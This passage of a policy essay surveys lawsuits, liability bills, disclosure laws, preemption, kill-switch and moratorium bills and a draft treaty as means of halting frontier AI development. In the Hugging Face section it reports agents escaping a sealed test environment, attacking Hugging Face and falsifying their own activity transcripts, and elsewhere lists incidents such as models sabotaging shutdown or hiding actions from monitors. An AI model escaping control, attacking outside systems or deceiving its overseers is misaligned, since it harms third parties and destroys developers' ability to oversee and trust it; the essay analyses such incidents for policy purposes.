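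The wording of a judge's order will also matter, because in California an appeal normally suspends an order to take new steps, such as building a better monitoring system, but leaves an order to refrain from something in force. Appeals can last for years. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. OpenAI would have trained many generations of models in a case that long, so halting development through a lawsuit would require a temporary order early on.

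### Documents, testimony and a seat in court

Secrecy makes it hard to hold developers responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that outsiders often know too little about a laboratory's tests and safety measures to check its claims or establish who is liable. A lawsuit can partly fix this, because a plaintiff whose case survives the first attempts to dismiss it can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

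California's investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not made public. The state says the company lost control of agents during testing in 80 or more incidents, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on the company almost seven weeks before suing it. A finding that the attack was foreseeable would also help later plaintiffs, who would otherwise have to prove foreseeability themselves.

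Companies can limit what the public learns by persuading a judge to seal documents or by settling before trial. Minnesota refused to let the tobacco companies keep their files secret. Its 1998 settlement with them opened tens of millions of pages, which researchers and other governments used for decades.

The tobacco suits also show that winning can give a government a stake in the defendant's survival. Later in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years, in payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its payments to the states. Attorneys general from dozens of states asked for a smaller bond. A state that collected a yearly share of an AI company's revenue might likewise defend the company against a proposal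 to stop its training.

### Bills that would make suing easier

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, a bill to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents do. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because most victims of a rogue agent will never have signed up for the model, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the aim as helping injured people recover damages, so the bill would make accidents more expensive for developers without giving anyone a new power to prevent them.

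In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced that the SAFE AI Act, which would also let officials block models, would impose civil penalties on companies that break its rules. The announcement did not mention private lawsuits. The December draft would also make developers liable for some of what their models do. The government can collect civil penalties before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over damages.

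The penalties in American AI laws are small, though, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes. The FRONTIER Act would impose larger ones, up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Even that is small compared with Anthropic's revenue.

An earlier draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, went further in one respect. Large developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow them, or face injunctions as well as penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A court could then hold a company to its own promise to pause. Such a law might have made Anthropic's 2023 policy an enforceable way to halt training, but it would also have given the company a strong reason to remove the promise sooner.

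The AI LEAD Act would make it harder for companies to use contracts to escape suits under the Act. The bill would void terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Bills like this may have better prospects from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the party is preparing legislation on company liability.

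### How a liability law can protect an industry

Congress has used liability law to start a dangerous industry before. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident at a nuclear reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers such as Westinghouse told Congress that they would not risk their companies for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of that year, operators bought the $60 million of insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and victims could collect no more than the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

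The act was due to expire after ten years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. People living near two planned power stations in North Carolina and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a federal judge found that the stations would probably not be finished without it. The Supreme Court accepted that finding in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) and upheld the cap. By capping liability, Congress probably prevented it from stopping at least some reactors.

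In return, victims can draw on a guaranteed fund, and after a serious accident they need not prove that the operator was careless. Since 1975, reactor owners have also had to contribute after an accident at any of their plants. This requirement now brings the fund to about $16 billion and gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but also a shared interest in keeping the cap on liability.

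The liability shields now proposed for AI developers require less of them. Illinois's *SB3444* (2026), a bill before the General Assembly, would free a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a developer that was only careless would lose their claim, and the bill's synopsis describes no fund to compensate them instead. The company in the example could skip the $3 billion of precautions and keep its whole $10 billion, unless a court found that reckless.

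A developer could also meet the bill's publication requirements through an agreement with a federal agency. Every major American developer already has a testing agreement with CAISI. If those agreements qualified, developers would gain protection in court from tests that cannot stop a model. In February, the bill was still in a Senate committee.

The federal RISE Act of 2025, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, is narrower. It would give developers conditional protection from liability and require them to publish information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). The protection covers errors that arise when professionals, such as doctors, use AI in their work, so it would do little for a company whose model escaped. The text on congress.wiki still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

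Some proposals would instead protect developers that pass an inspection. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given companies certified by private bodies a defence against some injury suits. Such a safe harbour can improve safety if the certifier is strict, since companies will spend money to qualify. But Weil's method would no longer work against a certified company, because a near miss would cost it little. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing one developer's proposals for regulation, argues that liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" is what would make a company face consequences for neglecting its other duties.

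State-backed insurance has more mixed effects. If the government promised to pay for AI disasters above some limit, developers would face less of the cost and investors would find the industry safer to fund. But the treasury could lose a lot of money in an accident, so its officials would have a reason to demand inspections and refuse to insure the most dangerous training runs. They could enforce those decisions only if the law let them withdraw the insurance and made it illegal to train without it.

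## What do disclosure laws add, and what does federal preemption remove?

Judges and insurers can act only on what they know about a developer, and most of what they need to know stays inside the company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, says all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It supports this approach on the grounds that more prescriptive rules would fall behind the technology.

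### What developers have to disclose

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the other two states followed its approach. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places most of the duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them.

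They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Cal OES keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. If a large developer fails to report, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

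SB 53 also protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, though California's general whistleblower law protects others who report violations. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

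SB 53 does not authorize any official to stop a model, however dangerous it is. The attorney general might use California's general law against unlawful business practices to make a company follow its framework, including any promise to pause. But the company writes the framework and can delete the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### What California and New York took out

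Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a much stronger law, SB 1047. The legislature approved it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a large model, according to Inside Global Tech's summary. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, and the protocol had to state when the developer would do this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, which analyses an earlier version of the bill, adds that companies operating large computer clusters would have had to check their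 customers and be able to cut off any resources used to train an advanced model, which would have given someone other than the developer the physical means to stop a run.

The bill would also have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the ban would not have covered use for training or reasonably evaluating the model. A company could therefore have created such a model, but not used it to write code for its successor.

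SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction against a company that neglected reasonable care, even if no one had been hurt. The company would have risked a fine only if critical harm followed. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the remedy without such harm as "only injunctive relief", but an injunction is more useful for a halt because it can stop a company and a fine can't. The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge to grant one.

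SB 53 contains none of these provisions, and it grew weaker as it went through the legislature. In July 2025 a committee proposed that developers at least disclose whether they could shut down a model, and that outside auditors check them every year from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted law has neither requirement. The July draft also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law a state department may only recommend changes to the legislature.

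New York weakened its bill in a similar way. The RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have barred developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included internal use, except for training and testing. The attorney general could have sought a court order as well as penalties.

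Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended version takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Required before training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
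| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat | $1m per violation | $10m, or $30m for a repeat | $1m, or $3m for a repeat |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's largest fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the largest fine under SB 53.

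Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act still creates an office in the state's financial regulator. The office can write rules, so it could demand more information from developers without a new law. But it can also charge them fees, so like the inspectorate imagined at the start, it would lose income if developers stopped developing models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in an environment it had meant to seal off. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents got around the controls separating them from one another and from the internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which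 OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part.

Officials said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage
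- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody was physically hurt, so the incident could qualify only as deception under SB 53. The falsified transcripts seem close to qualifying, since the law excludes only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and this was a test of hacking. But the developer has to decide whether the risk has materially increased, and LawAI doubts that any developer can judge that with confidence. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the internal model exceeded that threshold.

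The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report, because it covered loss of control that damaged property, whether or not deception had increased the risk. SB 1047, which Wiener says Newsom should have signed, would probably have required one within 72 hours, but it is less clear that the bill would have stopped OpenAI. The agents escaped during a test, and SB 1047 exempted reasonable testing, so the attorney general would have had to argue that this test was unreasonable or that OpenAI had broken its safety protocol.

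OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one involving deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, which fits physical accidents better than hacking. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but courts don't have to follow either.

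OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded the public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some meant to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If the internal model had attacked Hugging Face without Sol, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack to Europe, because the model was not on the European market.

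### What the authorities did with the news

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September that led to his lawsuit, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly started its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Newsom issued an executive order directing state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of incidents that would cover a break-in like this one. OpenAI had already asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

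News of the break-in led to action, but mostly under older laws. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in publicly, though SB 53 didn't require it to, and Bonta sued under laws that predate modern AI. His investigators also found many incidents that OpenAI had not made public. LawAI thinks prosecutors could also try the federal anti-hacking law, though courts would have to decide whose intent matters when an AI agent breaks in.

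As far as is publicly known, no authority ordered OpenAI to stop training or using the models involved. From August, the European Commission could have acted against Sol, which was on the EU market, but probably not against the internal model, which had done most of the damage.

### Evidence for later, or paperwork instead?

Supporters of disclosure laws see them as a way for legislators to learn enough to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that officials can check. Ziosi et al. call the law "a critical first step" and want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

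Newsom's expert group made a similar case before SB 53 passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that when officials receive reports of harm, they can check whether an existing regulator could deal with it and find out where they need new authority. That is roughly what happened after the break-in. California saw what was wrong with its definitions because the incident fell outside all of them, though the state learned this from the news and not from a report under the law.

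Disclosure also lets people outside government check whether a company keeps its commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published commitments with its conduct and said the company may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026, such a breach would only have been a broken promise. Now the attorney general can sue over it, though no one else can.

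Whistleblower protections may matter even more for a halt. SB 53 does not require a company to notify the state before or during a training run, so officials may first hear of a dangerous run from an employee. The attorney general could pass the warning to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, any of which might have powers that SB 53 does not grant.

Hartzog and colleagues call transparency a half measure. They argue that looking into a system does not always lead to understanding it, and that understanding it does not fix anything. They also think weak rules give the impression that lawmakers have done enough, and keep lawmakers from asking "whether some AI systems should exist at all". They want outright bans on the most dangerous designs.

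SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it defines dangerous capabilities and responds to them, but the law does not require the company to stop when a model reaches a particular capability. The duty to report on internal use may even discourage companies from looking for danger. They have to send Cal OES only summaries of the assessments they choose to make, so, as LawAI observes, a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. Cal OES also cannot make a company investigate an incident or answer further questions about it.

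Some people like the law for these reasons. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises California for choosing disclosure over "pre-deployment approvals" and for basing rules on demonstrated risks. Someone who thinks a halt would be a serious mistake can reasonably see SB 53 as the right amount of regulation.

SB 53 probably does little to entrench development, though. It leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, so, unlike the Illinois liability bill, it gives companies that comply no protection from lawsuits. Bonta sued OpenAI even though the company had broken no reporting duty. A company can still tell the public that it follows California's safety law, but after the summer of 2026 that claim was not very impressive.

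LawAI proposes amending the law to require developers to report any escape from their controls, any autonomous cyberattack and near misses, regardless of model size or whether harm followed. Cal OES could also demand records and testimony, bring in experts to examine the systems, and add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. It would know much more about the next break-in, but it would still have to ask a court or the legislature to stop anything.

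### Taking the decision away from the states

Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides a lower one's laws on the same subject. California's SB 53 does this on a small scale by barring the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot set stricter rules on this than the state does.

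The technology industry and its allies in Congress have tried to do the same to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so opponents of state regulation still needed Congress to pass preemption.

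The most detailed attempt at preemption came in June 2026, in the 269-page draft of Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. The sponsors presented this split as a compromise, but a halt is a rule about development, so the draft would have overridden any halt a state imposed. It would also have required audits of the largest developers twice a year.

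The draft would also have affected existing laws, because it would have barred states from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The sponsors described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning federal rules would replace them. Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft almost immediately.

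Preemption entrenches development more clearly than any other measure considered so far. People can argue about whether official approval through testing or licensing makes a later halt harder. Preemption bars a state legislature that becomes convinced of the danger from acting on it, whatever its voters want, for three years, which is a long time in this field.

There is still a serious case for national rules. A company cannot train a different model for each state, so the strictest state's rules can end up applying to the whole country. And if California banned frontier training, companies could move it to Texas. A federal law that let an agency halt training nationwide would do far more to make a halt possible than any state law could, so someone who wants a halt might sensibly accept preemption in exchange. But the June draft would have taken away the states' authority over development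 without giving a federal official the power to refuse a training run.

States can also do more than the Texas example suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. California might similarly ban the sale of models trained without certain precautions. A company could still train such a model elsewhere, but it couldn't sell the model in California, one of its largest markets.

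Even if Congress preempts state AI laws, states may still have some ways to restrict frontier development. Only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear reactors, but in 1976 California banned new ones until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because the state had justified it on economic grounds. A state could try something similar with the electricity that data centres use, though a judge might reject the economic justification if legislators had mostly debated the risk of extinction.

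The three leading bills of December 2026, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE, would all leave stronger state laws in force. No state yet has a law that lets an official stop a training run. But if Congress passed one of these bills, California could still bring back SB 1047, including its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

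## Do moratorium and shutdown bills supply what the other policies lack?

A few proposals call directly for a stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has two bills, one to freeze the construction of AI data centres and one to ban superintelligence. Two other bills would require developers to build a switch that turns off a dangerous model. MIRI has drafted a treaty under which countries would halt frontier development together.

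| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide | Enforcement | When the stop would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A running model, after an incident | The Homeland Security secretary | Audits, inspections, fines of up to $20m a day | No end stated |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress | Subpoenas and inspections, no stated penalty | When a new law expressly lifts it |
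| Superintelligence ban | Superintelligence for good, other advanced AI for a time | Congress, then a new department | Access to companies' sites, up to 20 years in prison | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Member countries | Chip registration, monitored data centres, inspections | When AI development no longer carries the risks behind the treaty |

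### Turning off a running model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in days earlier. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop running such a model, cut off its users and shut it down.

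The Homeland Security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors, escaping its developer's control, or doing something its developer did not intend that killed ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the order would stand. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

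But the bill does not mention training. If the secretary shuts down a company's best model, the company has to preserve the weights, which investigators will want to examine. It can still train a successor on the chips that used to serve the model's customers. The bill's list of possible actions is open-ended, so the secretary might try to forbid that training too, but a judge might not allow it.

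The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government would have to argue that the agents had left the test when they reached the internet. The broadcaster DW found a similar gap in companies' existing voluntary commitments, which would not have stopped a model still in testing.

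Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is weaker. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but only the companies could decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wondered whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

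Both bills could make it easier to argue for continued development, since people worry less about a machine they think someone can turn off. Politico reports that Moran expects AI to keep advancing and thinks it should. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes a supporter's hope that the House bill will help American AI accelerate.

### Freezing the supply of computing power

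Sanders introduced the data-centre moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The sponsors call it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), but it would pause construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading a data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale, or most sites above 20 megawatts with the dense or liquid-cooled servers that AI uses.

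Companies could still train models in the data centres they already had. Suppose effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold a year, through more chips and better methods. If the number of chips stopped growing but the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, effective compute would still grow by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

each year. After two years a company would have eight times as much as when it started, compared with 81 times without the moratorium. It could get more by moving chips from customers to training. This is a big reduction in speed, probably bigger than any other American bill would guarantee, but development would continue.

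The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and would publish reports every three months on each data centre's energy, water, noise, wages and jobs. These reports would show officials where the large sites are, but not how many chips they hold or what the chips are used for. New chips in an old building are much easier to hide than a half-built data centre, and the bill names no penalty for installing them, though the secretary could later refuse permits to violators.

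The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers and the environment, and expressly lifting the moratorium. But no Congress can bind the next one, so a later majority could lift the moratorium without meeting the other conditions.

The bill's conditions could also make development harder to halt once companies met them. They include sharing AI companies' wealth with the American people and providing union jobs at any new data centre. These are reasonable aims that address some of the public's main complaints about AI. But a household that received a yearly payment from AI profits would lose it in a halt, and union members who built data centres might lose their jobs.

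WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the federal bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. At least 12 states, however, had similar proposals by March, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*.

### Banning superintelligence

The second Sanders bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, targets development itself. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition could lead to years of argument, since a prosecutor could say that the best current models already match people across a broad range of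 tasks.

The bill's temporary pause has a clearer boundary. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

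No other American bill goes as far towards making a stop the default. Development would stay paused if the government did nothing, so companies would have reason to want a well-funded regulator as soon as possible. But a president who opposed the pause could appoint a friendly secretary, fill the posts and approve lax rules within months. The pause would then end without anyone having shown that the models were safe, and each company would have a charter from a Cabinet department to show its customers.

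People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could adjust the definition of advanced AI so that the threshold kept up with better training methods.

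The pause would begin before the department had any inspectors, though. Prosecutors could charge a company that kept training only if they found out about it. At typical speeds, 3,200 of Nvidia's H200 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore run an illegal project on about 3 per cent of them while the rest served customers. A visitor who saw only the building would notice nothing unusual. Without a list of who owns the chips and logs of the jobs they run, the ban would depend on companies' honesty and employees' willingness to report violations. In their summary, the sponsors promise monitoring at every stage of a model's life but do not mention a chip registry.

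The two Sanders bills would work better together. The pause alone would let companies keep building data centres, so they could train much larger models as soon as it ended. The construction freeze alone would let them keep training. A law that combined the two would stop large training runs and limit the jump in capability when the runs resumed.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass, though some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. The bill gained support after the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on the first day of the new Congress. Even with Democratic majorities, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

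### A treaty with inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from distrust between countries, a problem the American bills mostly leave for later. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor somewhat smaller runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's models. Members would register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check it.

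The size limit matters because small clusters are easy to hide. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster just under the limit could not train a forbidden model quickly. But if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after 40 months the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months. The treaty organisation would therefore have to keep lowering its limits.

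On paper, the draft treaty does best on the five questions. Inspectors would know where the chips are, large training runs would be illegal without anyone having to object, and the halt would apply in the countries most able to continue development. But the inspectors' careers would depend on the halt continuing, so they might keep it in place longer than the danger justified. That would worry Carlsmith, who wants someone to be able to end a halt.

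However, no government has agreed to the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that new methods of building AI could make the treaty less effective. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A member could also withdraw after giving notice, and the chips in its monitored data centres would still be on its territory.

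### Would a national halt give China the lead?

The most common objection to an American halt is that China would continue. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The size of that lead limits how long the United States could pause alone before China also had to stop.

Sanders's bills address foreign development in two ways. The superintelligence ban would make it official American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The data-centre bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, so developers in those countries would have to rely on the chips they already had or on other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The bill would also stop Americans from installing the hardware in new data centres, so Nvidia would lose most of its market.

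Leaders of frontier companies have said they would accept restraint if others did the same. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Such statements are easy to make while nobody can verify a pause, but they suggest that inspections could persuade some of these leaders to support one.

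Carlsmith's invented risks of extinction (50 per cent for racing, 10 per cent if both countries hold back and 60 per cent if only the rival races) give a rough idea of how much trust restraint requires. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then safer if

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50,

which is true whenever *q* is above 0.2. A government that cared only about extinction should therefore hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. Real governments also care about winning, and many doubt the danger. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and mutual restraint 4 per cent, few presidents would give up a lead for the difference. Restraint therefore seems feasible between two frightened governments that can inspect each other, and quite unlikely between the present ones.

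### Is a pause worse than no pause?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues to people who care mainly about catastrophic risk that a pause would be bad policy and even worse politics. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In his view, computing power limits each advance, so progress comes in steps that people can study. He adds that several private companies share the lead and that democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States paused alone, he expects chips, money and researchers to move elsewhere, beyond the reach of democratic governments.

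Leicht's political argument is more original. The coalition for a pause includes people worried about jobs, electricity bills, big companies and extinction, and those worried about extinction are the weakest group. When legislators bargain, he expects them to pass the domestic restrictions, claim a victory before the next election and leave the treaty for later. Campaigners would then get an incomplete pause that makes things worse by their own standards.

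The data-centre bill partly supports his view. Most of its conditions concern jobs, utility bills, the environment and the distribution of wealth, and it would not affect existing training runs. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on these dangers, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

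Leicht also argues that radicals help moderates only when some moderates want a milder version of the same thing. He found none in the spring of 2026, when moderate Democrats were calling the data-centre bill "idiocy". By December that part of his argument looked weaker. The SAFE draft, which has a Republican sponsor, would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which is close to a milder version of a pause. The summer's break-ins may have contributed more to this change than Sanders did.

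Leicht is probably too pessimistic about treaties as well. He says one country's refusal would defeat a treaty, because that country could host everyone else's AI development. But the country would need tens of thousands of chips, and very few companies can make them. If the countries where those companies operate joined the treaty, they could deny new chips to any country that stayed out. Leicht's warning becomes more persuasive after several years, when a dangerous model might need only a few hundred chips.

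Leicht prefers to start with disclosure and whistleblower protection, then add independent audits, then fix the specific failures the audits reveal. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may find this too slow. The plan also leaves open who could stop a training run if an audit found something alarming.

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to allow training of models more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers can guarantee their safety. To people who think the public isn't ready, it replies that someone has to build political will before the moment of decision. Organising protests, meetings with legislators and local groups takes years, and an emergency may leave only weeks. Senator Mark Warner unintentionally supported this view when he said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce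 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

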